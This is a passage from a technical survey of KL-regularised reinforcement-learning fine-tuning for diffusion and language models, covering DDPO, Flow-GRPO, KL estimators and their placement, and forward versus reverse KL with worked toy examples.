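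Black and colleagues also ran DDPO on the four *DPOK* prompts, training one model for all of them. Without a penalty, it scored higher than the published *DPOK* results, though with different training settings. But its aesthetic score on the wolf prompt began to drop within 25,000 reward evaluations.

Policy gradients can only reinforce what the model already produces. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion never succeeded at the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues think that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no reward to learn from. The model improved on this prompt because it was trained at the same time on prompts with other animals riding bikes.

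### Flow-GRPO and the value of the penalty

Most newer image generators are flow-matching models, which usually add no noise after the starting sample. This is a problem for DDPO, because a deterministic step has no density to differentiate. One can still compute the probability density of the final image, but this requires tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses space at every point, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. Deterministic generation also limits exploration, because the starting noise is the only source of variation.

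Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add fresh noise at every step during training and correct the direction of movement so that the distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a normal distribution again, and they can apply GRPO. With pure noise at $t = 1$ and the image at $t = 0$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ per square root of unit time, where $a$ sets the overall level. The penalty for a step of length $\Delta t$ is a multiple of the squared change in the predicted velocity $v$:

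$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2 \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{pre}}(x_t, t) \rVert^2.$$

At $a = 0.7$, the value that worked best, the multiplier makes the KL penalty for the same change in velocity 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$, near the finished image, as at $t = 0.9$.

That noise level is also about a quarter of the variance in the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. In general, only the memoryless schedule lets the trained model change its noise level and still sample from $p^*$, so a model trained with Flow-GRPO and then run without noise might not sample from $p^*$, even after perfect training.

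Training with 10 denoising steps instead of 40 was more than four times faster and did not lower the final reward. The finished model still generated images with 40 steps. The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without the KL penalty. The task score is GenEval accuracy for composition, text accuracy for text rendering, and PickScore for human preference. The other columns measure general image quality (DeQA) and predicted human preference (ImageReward) on DrawBench prompts.

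| | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition: pretrained | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Composition: no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Composition: with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering: pretrained | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text rendering: no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering: with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Human preference: pretrained | 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
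| Human preference: no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| Human preference: with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On composition and text rendering, the KL penalty barely lowered task scores and prevented a large loss of image quality. On human preference, training without the penalty made different random seeds produce nearly identical images, all in a single style, a problem that the average scores do not show.

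Liu and colleagues find that the penalty does more than stopping training early. With a well-chosen coefficient, training took longer but reached about the same reward as training without the penalty, and the images kept their quality. Black and colleagues had left the penalty out partly because earlier work on language models suggested that it might do no more than early stopping. Liu and colleagues' result is what one would expect if the penalty changes the optimum, since stopping early only picks a point on the way to the unpenalised optimum.

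### Doing without step probabilities

More recent work has moved away from the step probabilities that made DDPO possible. Choi and colleagues separately varied the policy-gradient loss, the sampler and the likelihood estimate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and found that the likelihood estimate mattered most. To compute their preferred estimate, they add fresh noise to a finished image and measure the network's error in predicting the way back. This error is the pretraining loss, and its negative is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, up to a constant. The estimate needs only the final image, so a fast deterministic sampler can generate the data and the program need not store the sampling path.

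This version raised GenEval accuracy from 0.24 to 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as Flow-GRPO. The starting point is lower than in the table, presumably because Choi and colleagues sampled without guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely but doubles the computation. The choice of loss made much less difference, and removing clipping had a negligible effect. Xue and colleagues had already shown with Advantage Weighted Matching that training on finished images can be much more efficient.

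However, the gap between the lower bound and the likelihood can change as the model trains, so a ratio computed from two bounds can be too high or too low. The result also depends on how much weight the loss gives to each noise level. *Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) kept PPO's clipping, replaced the likelihood ratio with the exponential of the change in prediction loss, and varied these weights on small CIFAR-10 images. More weight on high noise levels generally worked better for rewards for looking like a car, while a more even balance worked better for a reward for matching edge statistics. For three rewards, moving the emphasis from high to low noise during training beat the best fixed weighting tested. In pretraining, the weighting mostly affects efficiency and image quality, but in fine-tuning it also affects which changes the reward can bring about.

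*OP-GRPO* (2026) keeps the step probabilities but reuses older images, with importance ratios to correct for changes in the policy since those images were generated. Other methods carry the GRPO name but compute no likelihoods, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as weighted regression with normalised advantages. The distinction that Black and colleagues drew between policy gradients and weighted likelihood has largely disappeared in practice.

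### Backpropagating through the reward

If the reward is differentiable, there is a more direct way to climb the same objective. Once the random noise at every step is fixed, the finished image $x_0$ is an ordinary function of $\theta$. One can then differentiate

$$r(x_0) - \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert \rho_\theta(x_t, t) - \rho_{\text{pre}}(x_t, t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

with the chain rule, through the reward and back through all the denoising steps. Averaged over the noise, this is the gradient of the path objective, the same quantity that a policy gradient with the full penalty estimates. A policy gradient learns one number from each image, whereas backpropagation also learns how changing each part of the image would change the score. Uehara and colleagues accordingly describe it as much faster than PPO.

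The main drawback is memory use, because the chain rule needs intermediate results from every step. *DPOK* cites this and the risk of numerical instability as reasons for using a policy gradient instead. One remedy is to propagate the gradient through only the last few steps, and another is to use adjoint methods, such as Adjoint Matching. The approach doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a sampled token does not vary smoothly with $\theta$. For a reward such as a docking score, one would first have to train a differentiable approximation, and fine-tuning would then maximise the approximation instead of the score itself.

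## How the KL penalty is estimated, and why its place matters

The KL penalty compares two distributions over whole texts. There are too many texts to sum over, so training programs estimate the penalty from the model's own samples. An estimate can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient, because changing the weights also changes which samples the model draws.

### Three estimators

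The usual estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman. For a sample $x$ from the current model, let $w = p_{\text{pre}}(x)/p_\theta(x)$. (Most papers call this ratio $r$, which here stands for the reward.) The estimators are

$$\text{K1} = -\log w, \qquad \text{K2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad \text{K3} = w - 1 - \log w.$$

K1 is the log-ratio whose average defines the KL, so it is unbiased, but it can be negative for a single sample and varies a lot between samples. K3 adds $w - 1$ to K1. This term averages to zero because $\sum_x p_\theta(x)\, w = \sum_x p_{\text{pre}}(x) = 1$, so K3 is also unbiased. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. K2 is biased, but only slightly when the two models are close.

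Suppose the four-output model has reached $p^*$ at $\alpha = 1$, where the true KL is 0.314:

| | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.742 | −0.049 | −0.742 | 1.338 | 0.314 | 0.85 |
| K2 | 0.275 | 0.001 | 0.275 | 0.894 | 0.407 | 0.40 |
| K3 | 0.358 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.600 | 0.314 | 0.26 |

K3 is clearly the best of the three for measuring the KL here. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports the same result in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. For language models, using the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the sampled one, can reduce the noise further. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proves that a Rao–Blackwellised estimator of this type is unbiased and never has higher variance than K1.

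### The two terms of the gradient

Let $K(x)$ be any of these estimators. Its average is $\sum_x p_\theta(x) K(x)$, and both factors depend on $\theta$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[K] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla K(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[K(x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)].$$

The first term is the change in the estimator's value on a given sample, and the second is the change in how often the model draws that sample.

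Programs include the penalty in one of two places, and each gives only one of the terms. Putting it *in the reward* means subtracting $\alpha K(x)$ from $r(x)$ and treating the result as a fixed number, which gives the second term. Putting it *in the loss* means adding $\alpha K(x)$ to the quantity the software minimises by automatic differentiation. This gives the first term, because the software cannot differentiate through the random draw.

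**K1.** Putting K1 in the reward gives the penalised reward used in the policy gradient. This is correct because the gradient of K1, $\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$, averages to zero, which leaves only the second term. For the same reason, putting K1 in the loss does not restrain the model. Each sample contributes $\alpha \nabla \log p_\theta(x)$, so a larger coefficient only adds more noise.

**K3 in the loss.** Differentiating K3 gives $(1 - w)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)$, with the average

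$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{pre}}}[\nabla \log p_\theta(x)] = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped. (Tang and Munos call the swapped version "reverse", although most papers use that name for the original penalty.) It does pull the model towards $p_{\text{pre}}$, but the best trade-off with the reward is now

$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{pre}}(x)}{c - r(x)},$$

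where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Treating each of the four outputs as a single draw, with $\alpha = 1$, this gives B1 a probability of 0.526 instead of 0.381. The intended objective $J$ is then 0.692, compared with 0.742 at $p^*$.

GRPO made this placement popular, but Tang and Munos regard it as a bug whose restraining effect is accidental. They point out that $-\log w + \lambda(w - 1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the KL for any $\lambda$. In the loss, however, the restraint is proportional to $\lambda$, so it comes entirely from the $\lambda(w - 1)$ term, which was added only to reduce variance.

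**K3 in the reward.** The second term for K3 has the average

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}) - \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The two divergences are almost equal when the models are close, so the restraint nearly cancels. When the models are further apart, the swapped KL grows without limit as the model stops producing something that $p_{\text{pre}}$ produces, and the minus sign means this placement rewards that growth. In the table, A0 is already rarer than under the pretrained model. Its K1 value is negative, so the correct penalty pushes its probability back up, but its K3 value of 0.358 is above the average of 0.314, so K3 in the reward pushes its probability down further.

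**K2 in the loss.** The gradient of K2 is $\log\big(p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)$. K1 in the reward contributes the same term for every sample, so the average is the correct gradient. K2 has the wrong average and the software drops a term, but the two errors cancel. Kezhao Liu, Renbiao Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for samples from the current model in a note on the KL loss in RLHF. Fawkes and Hartford explain that the squared whole-path loss works the same way, with $p^*$ in place of $p_{\text{pre}}$.

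### Single tokens and whole texts

Programs usually compute the estimator for each token and add up the results. This is harmless for K1 in the reward, because the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the text. In the loss it causes a second error, the same one that *DPOK* makes with denoising steps, because it ignores an early token's effect on later divergences. If $\ell_s$ is the log-ratio $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{pre}})$ at token $s$, the full gradient is

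$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s\Big) \nabla \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big].$$

If K2 is applied to each token in the loss, its gradient keeps only the terms with $s = t$. Squaring the log-ratio of the whole text keeps the other terms too. If K3 is applied to each token in the loss, its gradient swaps the arguments of the KL at each position, but the preceding text is still drawn from the current model. Tang and Munos note that the result isn't even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts.

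They tested the consequences in simulations with 100 outputs and four samples per update. When the only goal was to reduce the KL, K1 in the loss let it drift upwards, while K3 in the loss reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient did. When a reward was added, the model trained with the correct gradient came closer to $p^*$ as the number of samples increased. With K3 in the loss, the error levelled off at a higher value because the model was converging to the other optimum.

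Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Using K1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL. Using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the model has moved little from the reference model.

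The second experiment started with a large KL between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model learned to imitate the larger by minimising this KL, without a reward. Using K3 in the loss reduced the KL very little, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The full gradient for whole texts reduced it faster still, especially with a baseline or with the irrelevant earlier tokens removed.

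### A Comedy of Estimators

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests K1 and K3 more extensively, in both the reward and the loss. It begins with a toy model of binary sequences, in which the probability that the next digit is 1 depends on how many 1s came before. The model is simple enough that the KL and its gradient can be computed exactly. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only K1 in the reward had a small gradient bias, and K3 in the reward had the largest. K1 in the loss had fairly low variance but high bias, because its gradient averages zero whatever the true gradient is.

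They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt, and the baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other four. They used each batch for one update, so the samples came from the current model.

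| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable at two of four coefficients for Qwen, three of four for Llama |
| K3 in the reward | correct minus swapped | partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| K3 in the loss | swapped, token by token | stable |

When Qwen's training was stable with K1 in the loss, its accuracy was about the same as without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages to zero. When Shah and colleagues made four updates from each batch, Qwen's training collapsed at every coefficient they tested with K1 in the loss, but remained stable with K1 in the reward.

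K3 in the loss was stable despite its bias. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because it resembles distillation, with the pretrained model as the teacher. At each position in the current model's texts, it pulls the next-token probabilities towards those of the pretrained model. This still restrains the current model, although it differs from the restraint in the objective.

The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained with the two stable placements after 250 updates. MATH500 and MATH² are mathematics tests. The last three columns show results on college-level questions from the MMLU benchmark, which were not part of the training task.

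| | MATH500 | MATH² | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 43.0 | 22.6 | 28.2 | 25.0 | 39.8 |
| K1 in the reward, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 64.0 | 36.4 | 50.8 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| K3 in the loss, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 61.3 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
| K1 in the reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 61.4 | 34.6 | 41.9 | 35.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama before training | 32.6 | 9.7 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 59.2 |
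| K1 in the reward, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 48.1 | 22.6 | 67.1 | 51.6 | 79.6 |
| K3 in the loss, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 41.9 | 19.3 | 61.5 | 51.2 | 78.7 |
| K1 in the reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 46.2 | 19.9 | 61.7 | 47.6 | 76.8 |

At the same coefficient, K1 in the reward scored higher on all five tests for both models. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the other subjects. For Llama it was 16% and 4%, so the correct gradient did not consistently help more outside the training task.

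Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. However, the same coefficient may not restrain the model equally in both setups, and in these experiments less restraint generally gave higher accuracy. For Qwen, K3 in the loss with a coefficient of 0.05 scored within two points of K1 in the reward with a coefficient of 0.1 on every test, so much of the gap could come from K3 in the loss being the stronger penalty. The Llama results fit this explanation less well. A comparison at equal KL would be more informative. Tang and Munos made one at low KL and found little difference.

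Two further experiments support the theory without settling this point. The first put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. With Qwen at a coefficient of 0.1, using either K1 or K3 in both places beat using K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on the other subjects. In the second, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance, and training without any penalty did best.

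### Samples from an older model

When sampling and training run in parallel, the samples come from a slightly older model, $p_{\text{old}}$, so none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient. Weighting each sample by the probability ratio of the whole text would correct the bias, but this ratio varies enormously for long texts.

Shah and colleagues tested the placements in this setting with a coefficient of 0.005 and samples up to about ten updates old. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training was stable on both tasks only with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. So the penalty was useful here, although it had lowered accuracy when the samples were fresh. For the Qwen2.5 model, K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on all five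 tests, with 66.4% against 63.7% on MATH500 and 66.6% against 62.0% on biology.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify an inconsistency in GRPO, which multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ but leaves the KL term unweighted. Multiplying K3 by the same ratio corrects this, and also restores the missing gradient term if the software differentiates the ratio. With fresh samples the ratio equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla \log p_\theta$, so the derivative of ratio times K3 is $\nabla \text{K3} + \text{K3}\, \nabla \log p_\theta$. The average of this derivative is the correct KL gradient at each token, but it omits the token's effect on later tokens.

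Zhang and colleagues derive matching losses for both directions of KL. They also show that K3 estimates the *unnormalised* KL, which includes a correction for distributions that don't sum to one. After 400 updates, their method with clipped importance ratios and the original direction of KL scored 57.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 50.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 37.5% and 33.5% for GRPO. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, is a fairer comparison because their method borrows several of its techniques. It scored 54.4% and 44.7%. The swapped direction of KL did better than the original on the 2024 problems (59.1%) and worse on the 2025 ones (48.3%). Their method measures the KL from a recent copy of the model, which is replaced periodically, so the tilt accumulates and the results don't show how well the method would reach a fixed $p^*$.

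### A moving anchor and top-k KL

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree with the advice to put K1 in the reward. They accept that doing so gives the correct gradient for whole texts, but object that it penalises each token for the divergence of every later token. This adds a lot of noise in long chains of reasoning. They recommend a token-level penalty in the loss when answers are long and the rewards are reliable.

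Their main evidence comes from a search agent based on Qwen2.5-3B. WARP, an existing method with a whole-text penalty, averaged 10.6% on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. This compares two complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Shah and colleagues got better results with K1 in the reward, but their MATH answers had at most 1,024 tokens. The correct gradient is plausibly worth its extra noise for short answers and not for long ones, but neither paper tests this directly.

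Zhang and Ba also replace the fixed pretrained model with an *exponential moving average* of the trained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{anchor}} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta.$$

They recommend $\eta = 0.99$, with an update every ten training steps. As in Advantage Weighted Matching, a moving anchor only slows the model's changes. If training converges, the anchor catches up with the model and the gradient of the penalty is zero. The stationary points are therefore those of the reward alone, and $p^*$ is no longer the target.

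A strong penalty can make the model overshoot its anchor. Zhang and Ba prove that, when gradients change slowly, the distance between the model and its anchor stays stable if the product of the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is below $1 + \eta$. (The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights.) If the product is between $\eta$ and $1 + \eta$, the distance oscillates before it settles.

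Their second change, *top-k KL*, reduces the noise in the token-level penalty. Computing the KL exactly at each position requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which takes too much memory. Top-k KL computes the terms for the $k$ most probable tokens exactly and estimates the rest from one extra sampled token. Adding the two gives the right value but a slightly wrong gradient, because the total probability of the top $k$ tokens depends on the weights. A correction term with zero value but a non-zero gradient makes the estimator unbiased for any $k$. The main experiments use $k = 32$.

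The search agent's average accuracy across the seven datasets was:

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| With moving anchor and K3 in the loss | 34.8 |
| With moving anchor and top-k KL, original direction | 36.4 |
| The same, with a term that spreads out the next-token probabilities | 42.5 |
| With moving anchor and top-k KL, swapped direction | 42.3 |

K3 in the loss and top-k KL in the swapped direction give the same token-level gradient on average when samples come from the current model. The gain from 34.8% to 42.3% therefore probably comes mostly from lower noise. Dropping the sampled part, which makes the estimate slightly biased, barely changed the result (42.2%). The original KL direction needed an extra term to perform comparably, apparently because it let the model's next-token probabilities become too concentrated. On six mathematics benchmarks, the moving anchor raised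 the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%.

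## One target, three losses: how the gradients compare

Weighted maximum likelihood, path consistency learning (PCL) and policy gradients all train the model towards the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$. They differ in how they measure the model's distance from it and in which samples they need.

| | Weighted maximum likelihood | Path consistency learning | Policy gradients, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
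| Distance from $p^*$ | forward KL | squared error in the log-probability | reverse KL |
| Samples | steps by the pretrained model, from any partial output | any that cover the possible outputs | the current model's, or a recent version's with importance ratios |
| Soft values or $Z$ | soft values, or final rewards in their place | soft values for single steps, $Z$ for whole paths | neither, though a baseline reduces noise |
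| At $\alpha = 0$ | undefined | undefined | plain reward maximisation |

Multiplying the PCL error by $\alpha$ removes the division by zero at $\alpha = 0$. But the loss at that point becomes the squared gap between the reward and its estimated value, which doesn't depend on the model's probabilities and so can't train them.

### With the model's own samples, PCL is a policy gradient

Let $R_\theta(x) = r(x) - \alpha \log \big(p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$ be the penalised reward, with whole-path probabilities in the case of a diffusion model. The whole-path error is then

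$$e(x) = \log Z_\phi + \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)} - \frac{r(x)}{\alpha} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(R_\theta(x) - \alpha \log Z_\phi\big),$$

where $Z_\phi$ is the current estimate of $Z$. For a fixed sample, only $\log p_\theta(x)$ depends on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla \tfrac{1}{2} e(x)^2 = e(x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(R_\theta(x) - \alpha \log Z_\phi\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x).$$

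Apart from the factor $-1/\alpha$, this is the REINFORCE term for the same sample, with $\alpha \log Z_\phi$ as the baseline. Over samples from the current model, the baseline term averages to zero and the mean gradient is $-\nabla J/\alpha$. Trust-PCL measures the error in units of reward, as $\alpha e$, which changes the factor to $-\alpha$. The sign is negative because training minimises the loss but maximises $J$. Deleu and colleagues give this proof in an appendix, and note that Malkin and colleagues had derived a similar result for GFlowNets.

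The proof doesn't differentiate through the sampling. Doing so would add the term $\mathbb{E}[\tfrac{1}{2} e^2\, \nabla \log p_\theta]$, which would lower the probability of paths with large errors, including good ones. Automatic differentiation leaves this term out by default.

The two methods therefore differ only in their baselines. REINFORCE usually uses the average penalised reward of the current batch, while PCL can learn $\log Z_\phi$ across batches. On the model's own samples, the average error is $\log Z_\phi - J(p_\theta)/\alpha$, so training moves $\log Z_\phi$ towards $J(p_\theta)/\alpha$. The learned $\log Z_\phi$ is in effect a running average of the penalised reward, divided by $\alpha$. It converges to the true $\log Z$ only if the model reaches $p^*$.

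Losses with the same average gradient can still differ in noise. *DiffusionOPD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one image model to imitate several specialised ones, so the target distribution for each denoising step is known. The reverse KL at a step is then a squared difference between two means, which can be differentiated directly. The paper compares this with a PPO-style loss whose gradient contains an extra term, the KL times $\nabla \log p_\theta$ of the sampled step. The KL doesn't depend on which step the model samples, so this term averages to zero and only adds noise. An ordinary policy gradient would use the log-ratio of the sampled step instead of the KL, and the corresponding term would then contribute to the average gradient. Fine-tuning towards $p^*$ can't use the direct formula without good estimates of the soft values.

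### Samples from another source

The formula for a single sample holds wherever the sample comes from. But if the samples come from some other distribution $\mu$, the average of the formula over them is no longer the gradient of $J$, and the baseline no longer cancels.

In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, suppose the model computes the letter's probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling two scores, or *logits*, one for A and one for B. Before fine-tuning, the policy gradient for B's logit is 0.111. Whole-path PCL on the model's own samples gives the same update, whatever $\log Z_\phi$ is. If the four outputs instead appear equally often in the data, the PCL update is 0.159 when $\log Z_\phi$ has its correct value of 0.742. The update is 0.381 if $\log Z_\phi$ is 0 and −0.219 if $\log Z_\phi$ is 2, which would make B less likely.

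The minimum stays the same because the data cover all four outputs. An error in $\log Z_\phi$ therefore affects the early updates but not the solution, as long as $\log Z_\phi$ is also trained.

The same algebra applies to a policy-gradient program that reuses old samples without importance ratios. If it recomputes the penalty with the current model's probabilities and subtracts the batch average, its update is proportional to the gradient of the VarGrad loss. The update no longer follows the gradient of $J$, but it is still zero at $p^*$. It wouldn't be zero there if the program kept the penalties it computed when it drew the samples.

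### The first update in the four-output example

Normalised weighted likelihood divides each weight $e^{r/\alpha}$ by $Z$. Its update for B's logit is B's target probability minus its current probability, $0.429 - 0.2 = 0.229$, which is about twice the policy gradient update.

To compare the two, let $\Delta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p^*(x)$. At $\alpha = 1$ and with samples from the current model, both updates are averages of $\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$ times a multiplier. For the policy gradient with $\log Z$ as the baseline, the multiplier is $-\Delta$. For the forward KL it is $p^*/p_\theta - 1 = e^{-\Delta} - 1$, where the $-1$ is also a baseline. Before fine-tuning, the current model is the pretrained model, and the multipliers are:

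| | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient and on-policy PCL | −0.742 | −0.049 | −0.742 | 1.338 |
| Normalised weighted likelihood | −0.524 | −0.048 | −0.524 | 2.810 |

The exponential gives B1 much more influence, because B1 is the output that the model most underproduces.

Forward KL gives B a larger update than the policy gradient does, partly because it in effect values each letter as if the model had already learned the best digits. These soft values are 0.405 for A and 1.504 for B. The policy gradient uses the average reward that follows each letter under the current digits, 0.347 for A and 1.040 for B, so its update to B's logit is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.693 = 0.111$. If the model had learned the best digits, that update would be $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.099 = 0.176$. One-step PCL with correct soft values gives 0.176 from the start. The rest of the gap, from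 0.176 to 0.229, comes from forward KL's exponential weighting.

A higher learning rate wouldn't make the methods equivalent, because they also divide their effort differently:

| Update to the logit for | B | 1 after A | 1 after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient and on-policy PCL | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.104 |
| Normalised weighted likelihood | 0.229 | 0.095 | 0.167 |

The pretrained model visits A four times as often as B, and the policy gradient makes its largest change to the digit after A. Weighted likelihood concentrates on the path to B1.

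### Close to the target and far from it

The difference disappears as the model approaches $p^*$. Write $p_\theta(x) = p^*(x)\,(1 + \varepsilon(x))$, where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero under $p^*$ because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^3 + \dots\big],$$

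$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}\varepsilon^3 + \dots\big].$$

Near the optimum, the two KL directions agree to second order, so their gradients agree to first order. The multipliers also agree to first order, since $e^{-\Delta} - 1 \approx -\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is small. Fawkes and Hartford scale all their *f*-divergences to have the same second derivative where $\Delta = 0$, so that gradient sizes match near convergence.

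Suppose the digits are already optimal and B has probability 0.40 instead of the optimal 0.429. The update to B's logit is 0.0286 for forward KL and 0.0283 for reverse KL. If B's probability is 0.001, the update is 0.428 for forward KL and 0.0066 for reverse KL. The reverse KL update is so small because the current model almost never samples B. The larger forward KL update requires data that contain B.

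### When the model cannot represent the target

So far the model could represent $p^*$ exactly. Now take a model that generates two bits independently, with an adjustable probability for each. The target assigns probability 0.49 to each of 00 and 11, and 0.01 to each of 01 and 10. This is $p^*$ at $\alpha = 1$ if the pretrained model is uniform over the four outcomes and the reward is $\ln 49 \approx 3.89$ for matching bits and 0 otherwise.

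Independent bits can't match this target, because the second bit has to depend on the first. Minimising each direction of KL gives:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Best by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Best by reverse KL | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.953 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

(The mirror image, with 95% on 00, is just as good by reverse KL.)

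Minimising forward KL matches the frequency of each bit. In the target, each bit equals 1 with probability 1/2, so the best fit is the pretrained model itself. Weighted maximum likelihood, even if optimised perfectly, would therefore leave the model unchanged, with mismatched bits in half its outputs. Minimising reverse KL concentrates the model on one of the two good outputs, cuts the share of mismatched pairs to under 5%, and raises $J$ from 1.95 to 2.55.

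This contrast is a textbook result, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Bishop and Minka. According to *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026), forward KL may be "mean-seeking" when the model is less expressive than its target. That term fits the two-bit case better than "mode-covering", because the forward-KL model covers both good outputs but gives the bad ones just as much probability.

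With a limited model, the result of PCL depends on the training data. On the model's own samples, PCL has the same stationary points as reverse KL, so it ends near 00 or 11 from almost any starting point. With a learned $Z$ and data that contain all four outputs equally often, its best fit again gives each output a probability of 0.25.

The starting model also affects which KL direction causes less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) modelled a network that has to learn a new peak while keeping an old one. Training with forward KL preserved more of the old peak when the model was a single bell curve, but reverse KL preserved more when the model had two peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model. The paper also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty and found that the penalty contributed little to reinforcement learning's lower forgetting.

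If either the forward or the reverse KL is below $\delta$, no output's probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance, and that distance is the same in both directions. *TMPO* derives the result for forward KL and is wrong to call it a diversity guarantee that reverse KL can't offer. By this bound, an output with a target probability of 0.49 can't disappear unless the reverse KL is at least 0.48. The best achievable reverse KL in the two-bit case is 0.67, so the bound doesn't rule out losing such an output there.

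If the second bit can depend on the first, as it can in an ordinary language model, both directions of KL have their minimum at the target. In general, weighted likelihood, PCL and policy gradients reach the same $p^*$ if the model is flexible enough, the samples cover everything $p^*$ can produce, and the optimisation is perfect. Real training never fully meets these conditions, so the choice of loss still matters.

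### Reward maximisation and distribution matching

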